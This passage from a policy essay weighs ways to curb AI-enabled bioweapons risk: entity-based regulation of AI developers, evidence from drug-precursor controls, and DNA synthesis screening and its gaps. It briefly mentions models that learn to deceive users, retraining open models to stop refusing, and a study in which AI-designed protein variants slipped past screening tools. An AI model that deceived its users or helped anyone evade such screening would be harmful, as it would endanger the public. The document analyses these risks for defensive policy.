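Ball and Ramakrishnan, who also object to compute thresholds, reject use-based rules as the main way to govern the most advanced AI. They argue that some dangers arise during training, before there is any use to regulate. For example, if a model has learned to deceive people, its users have little chance of noticing and may be the victims. Legislators would also have to list the risky uses in advance, but the most capable models may create kinds of work that do not yet exist.

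Ball and Ramakrishnan also deny that use-based rules are necessarily less burdensome. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025. It would have required companies that develop, distribute or use AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, credit, insurance and similar opportunities. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed the paperwork just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that such burdens would discourage companies from trying AI at all.

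The example is weaker than it looks when applied to dangerous information. HB 1709 was about discrimination, which can occur in millions of ordinary decisions, so a law against it must cover many companies, whereas a use-based law on weapons would cover very few. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a small business filling out the forms, even though they say the bill exempted small businesses. Their first argument is harder to answer.

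Their alternative is entity-based regulation, which applies to a company based on what kind of company it is. American law treats many banks and insurers this way, since their products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the firm can make a safe product risky. The sample wording in their paper covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. Annual spending is easier for a legislature to follow than the technical features of models, and a high threshold exempts start-ups.

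Once covered by the law, a company could face requirements ranging from disclosing its riskiest activities to constant government inspection like that at nuclear plants. Between these extremes, the law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose between these options. A company could report regularly on new abilities in all its systems, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

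Supervising AI companies also catches dangers that a test of one model would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose strongest model is a skilled agent but has never learned certain secret data about biological threats, while a much weaker model at the same company has. Each might pass its own test, yet the two could be dangerous together. A regulator could ask the company how it keeps the two models apart.

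A capability threshold also gives a developer a reason not to look too closely at what its model can do, because discovering a dangerous ability can bring the company under the law. The spending trigger weakens that incentive, since a company that falls under the law because of its budget is covered whatever it finds.

A developer that spends $1.2 billion might try to stay below $1 billion by dividing the work among three subsidiaries that spend $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this manageable, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and so few firms spend this much that the split would be obvious.

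Small developers are a much bigger problem. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model from which it developed V3.1, at under $6 million, not counting earlier research. A company can publish a model that answers almost anything without a billion-dollar budget, and retraining an open model to stop refusing costs even less. The sample definition also covers only models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks, so it would exclude a laboratory that built a specialised tool for redesigning viruses, however much the laboratory spent.

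Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that entity-based regulation might not be adequate if models well behind the leaders could help many people make bioweapons, and they "do not have any very good answer" to this. They think strict limits on possessing and using powerful models might then be needed, but that these would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between countries. They more confidently support a massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Ng and Howard also look for protection outside the model. Ng wants officials to list the steps an attacker would have to take and close off those paths, while Howard would secure chemical laboratories and the machines that print DNA.

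## Controlling the materials an attacker needs

Ng's and Howard's proposals to restrict an attacker's supplies would control actual substances and equipment, so they don't depend on an analogy with controlled substances. They would also avoid most free-speech objections, and a virologist could still ask a chatbot anything. But they work only when an attack depends on something that sellers can recognise and attackers can't easily replace. The history of methamphetamine offers some of the best evidence on how often that is true.

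### Methamphetamine precursors

In the 1990s, American methamphetamine producers relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Making either one takes a large industrial plant, so few companies do it. In mid-1995 the US government acted against suppliers to the illegal trade. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) used data from California to measure what followed.

| Measure | Change after the action | Recovery |
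|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50 per cent | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35 per cent | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50 per cent | Near their old level within 18 months |

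Methamphetamine use among people the police arrested also fell by 55 per cent, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial drop in property or violent crime. The action clearly worked for a while. In a later paper, the same economists call it one of the largest and most abrupt cuts in drug supply in any developed country in 40 years, so ordinary controls will probably do less.

That paper, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* by Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), examines a more typical measure. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted the sale of cold medicines that contain the two precursors. Shops had to limit how much each customer bought and keep the medicines out of reach, and most states also made customers show identification. Because the states acted at different times, the researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

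The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent and domestic production by about 25 per cent. But the researchers found no rise in price after adjusting for purity, and no change in drug arrests or in positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals. Drug use stayed about the same, apparently because users switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico rose at about the same time. Fewer home laboratories meant fewer toxic fires and dumps, which was worthwhile, but the laws also inconvenienced people with colds.

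Producers had adapted to earlier laws too. A 1988 law covered the precursors only as bulk powder, so producers turned to tablets. Congress restricted ephedrine tablets in 1993, and larger sales of other products in 1996, but exempted blister packs, which became the next source. People can use a list of precursors, or a list of restricted facts, to find what it leaves out.

Weapons differ from drugs in ways that mostly make controls more effective. Methamphetamine has many paying customers, so anyone who finds a new source of ephedrine can make a fortune. Someone planning a single attack has no such market encouraging others to find materials. The state laws also reduced the number of small laboratories the most, and small-time producers probably resemble the novices a chatbot might help. However, a drug law can do some good by cutting supply by a quarter, while an attacker may need to succeed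 only once.

### How synthesis screening works

Synthetic DNA is the nearest thing to a precursor in biology. A scientist enters a genetic sequence on a supplier's website, and the supplier makes the DNA and mails it. Suppliers can make whole genes this way, and scientists can join the pieces into the genome of a virus. In 2009 several companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to guard against misuse. Their voluntary checks have become the model for government rules.

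1. **The order.** The customer submits the sequence and says who is buying it. If a university purchasing office places the order, the person who will use the DNA may be someone else.
2. **The sequence check.** Software compares the order with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The threshold is a length. Under a 2024 US framework, suppliers checked each stretch of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and the new American policy covers every order of 50 or more.
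3. **The customer check.** The supplier confirms the customer's identity. If the order contains a sequence of concern, it also asks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. US health department guidance, which ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes, recommends checking every recipient and keeping a record whenever such DNA changes hands.
4. **The follow-up.** A vaccine laboratory with a good explanation gets its DNA. If the supplier can't resolve its doubts, it refuses the order and reports it. The new American policy also has the screening service report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must keep their records for at least eight years.

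This is recognisably a substance-control regime, with a list, a threshold, a check on the buyer and a paper trail. Because a sequence is an exact string of letters, software can simply compare it with a list, whereas a filter on chatbot answers has to assess how useful a paragraph of advice would be.

### The law in late 2026

The White House issued the new American policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who takes federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory), from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Until now the government has relied mainly on suppliers' assurances,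 according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

An institution that violates the requirements can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut competitors that do. The next administration could also rewrite the policy, and NIST has no guaranteed budget for its role.

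Closing these gaps would take a statute. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Secretary to write binding rules. According to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), suppliers would have to screen both orders and customers. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, but neither has passed, and both will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they pass before then. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

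Industry opposition is not the main obstacle. NTI reports that major American synthesis companies have endorsed a law covering the whole US market, since it would also bind their cheaper rivals. In GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, published in June, AI developers and biologists who disagree about AI policy in general also asked legislators to make screening compulsory.

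The European Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 would require sellers of synthetic DNA to check orders and customers. It was not yet law in July 2026, when politicians and companies were still debating the act's wider aims, according to The Munich Eye's *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures*. The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024.

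*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers will screen orders to keep their access to the US market, even without a treaty. That seems plausible for large exporters but less so for small suppliers with only local customers.

### The proteins that screening missed

A sequence check can only find what its software recognises. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, tested whether AI could be used to evade these checks. The researchers used freely available protein-design software to produce altered versions of toxins and other proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the screening tools that suppliers use. The tools could not reliably detect the altered versions, and thousands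 got through.

The team included people who build and run screening tools, and they wrote and deployed patches before the paper appeared. Detection improved greatly, especially for the versions most likely to work like the originals. Patching was much faster than drug scheduling, where a petition can take nine years. But a patch protects only the suppliers that install it, and some suppliers never screen at all.

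The study examined detection and did not establish that anyone could make the altered proteins. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University took the risk seriously but said that turning a sequence into a useful quantity of working toxin requires expertise, equipment, time and money. Some of the designs may be impractical to produce. Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire thought it would be harder to predict dangerous proteins that nobody has designed yet.

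The software will need more repairs after this one. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further patches. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects and so has reason to defend the method, but they concede that screening could become less robust than they had hoped. A law should therefore require regular tests of the software, as the American policy does. NTI wants those tests to include AI-designed sequences.

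### What forecasters expect

No one can test by experiment whether screening prevents epidemics, so the main evidence on its overall value is expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table gives the experts' median answers.

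| Scenario | Estimated risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory screening | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk and the two measures together remove 0.85, or nearly nine-tenths of the increase. If an epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the measures would save 850 lives a year on average. If the estimates are roughly right, that is a large benefit for something as cheap as checking orders.

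The result depends on policies that governments have not adopted. The safeguards on models included protection against jailbreaks and a requirement to keep the weights of the most advanced ones closed, but anyone can now download models only months behind the best closed ones. The forecasters also assumed that major economies would require suppliers to screen customers and orders, which no American law yet does for private buyers. Because the 0.4 per cent figure combines the two measures, a legislature can't use it to judge what screening alone would achieve.

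Such a survey can show which measures informed people expect to help and where they disagree, but not whether the measures work. Events are unlikely to show that soon either, because an epidemic of this kind would happen only about once in 333 years at an annual risk of 0.3 per cent, or once in 67 years at 1.5 per cent. If 2028 passes without one, that will give little reason to prefer one estimate over the other.

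The experts' forecasts about AI were easier to check, and they were poor. Most expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 matched them within months of the survey. That error doesn't prove that the experts also misjudged the danger. In a later exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, and the generalists did better than the specialists. After seeing how little the models had helped novices, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. Their estimates also moved closer together, perhaps only because they had all seen the same results.

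### Suppliers, machines and other sources

*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Many are in poorer countries whose governments have not considered the issue, so the gap may be due more to neglect than to resistance.

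Monrad and colleagues aim for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030. Suppose 80 per cent did, and nine in ten of those recognised a dangerous order. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would then face a 72 per cent chance of detection, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid detection by ordering from one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers are lax. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for the public to judge whether screening is working.

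Benchtop synthesisers let users make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. The new American policy requires new machines to block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned that the rule leaves out the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but does not require it. According to Monrad and colleagues, nobody appears to be working full-time on securing benchtop machines.

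An old synthesiser resembles an open-weight model, because its maker can't add a safeguard once somebody else has it. But the owner of a synthesiser can't make a thousand copies of it for free, and it eventually breaks down or runs out of supplies. The problem should shrink as laboratories replace their machines, provided the replacements have the lock.

An attacker may also be able to get a dangerous organism without synthetic DNA. Gronvall points out that scientists can alter existing DNA without building it from scratch, and some pathogens occur in nature or are stored in laboratory freezers. Sentinel Bio has begun a programme on live pathogens and on companies that do laboratory work for hire. Each of these would need its own checks, which would add to the burden on honest scientists. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the American policy but already expects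 it to create a lot of work for university biosafety staff.

### When material controls are enough

Nuclear weapons are the best case for controlling materials and leaving information alone. Three young physicists at Livermore designed a bomb from unclassified sources, but they could not have built it without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Producing either material takes an industrial plant that is hard to hide. Inspectors can account for stocks by weight, and few legitimate buyers need either material. With these controls available, stopping a chatbot from explaining how a bomb works adds very little protection.

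Homemade explosives meet fewer of these conditions, because their ingredients have ordinary uses. The EU's concentration limits help, but they depend on shopkeepers noticing suspicious buyers. Restricting information adds little here too, since recipes have circulated for decades and a single attack usually has limited reach. Governments can reasonably rely mainly on material controls and criminal law.

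For pandemic viruses, material controls should complement restrictions on AI. Unlike a drug, a virus reproduces, so an attacker needs only a tiny amount to start with, and a single DNA order that screening misses could be enough. Screening is still valuable because it works even if the attacker uses an open model that refuses nothing. Safeguards on models may also stop people who would have avoided suppliers that screen.

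Refusals and screening also protect each other. A model that told customers how to evade the checks would weaken screening everywhere, so such advice belongs on any schedule of restricted answers. If refusals stopped half of all attackers and screening stopped 72 per cent of the rest, 14 per cent would get through. The true figure would probably be higher, because someone skilled enough to get past one barrier is more likely to get past the other.

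Cyberattacks have no equivalent of a precursor chemical. The attacker needs a computer and an internet connection, which no government could restrict to legitimate uses, and the software under attack is already installed on millions of machines. The only scarce materials are the chips that run the largest models, and an attacker can rent time on them or use a smaller model. Material controls therefore can't replace safeguards on models in preventing cyberattacks. The alternatives are to monitor accounts, prosecute attackers and repair vulnerable software before anyone exploits it.
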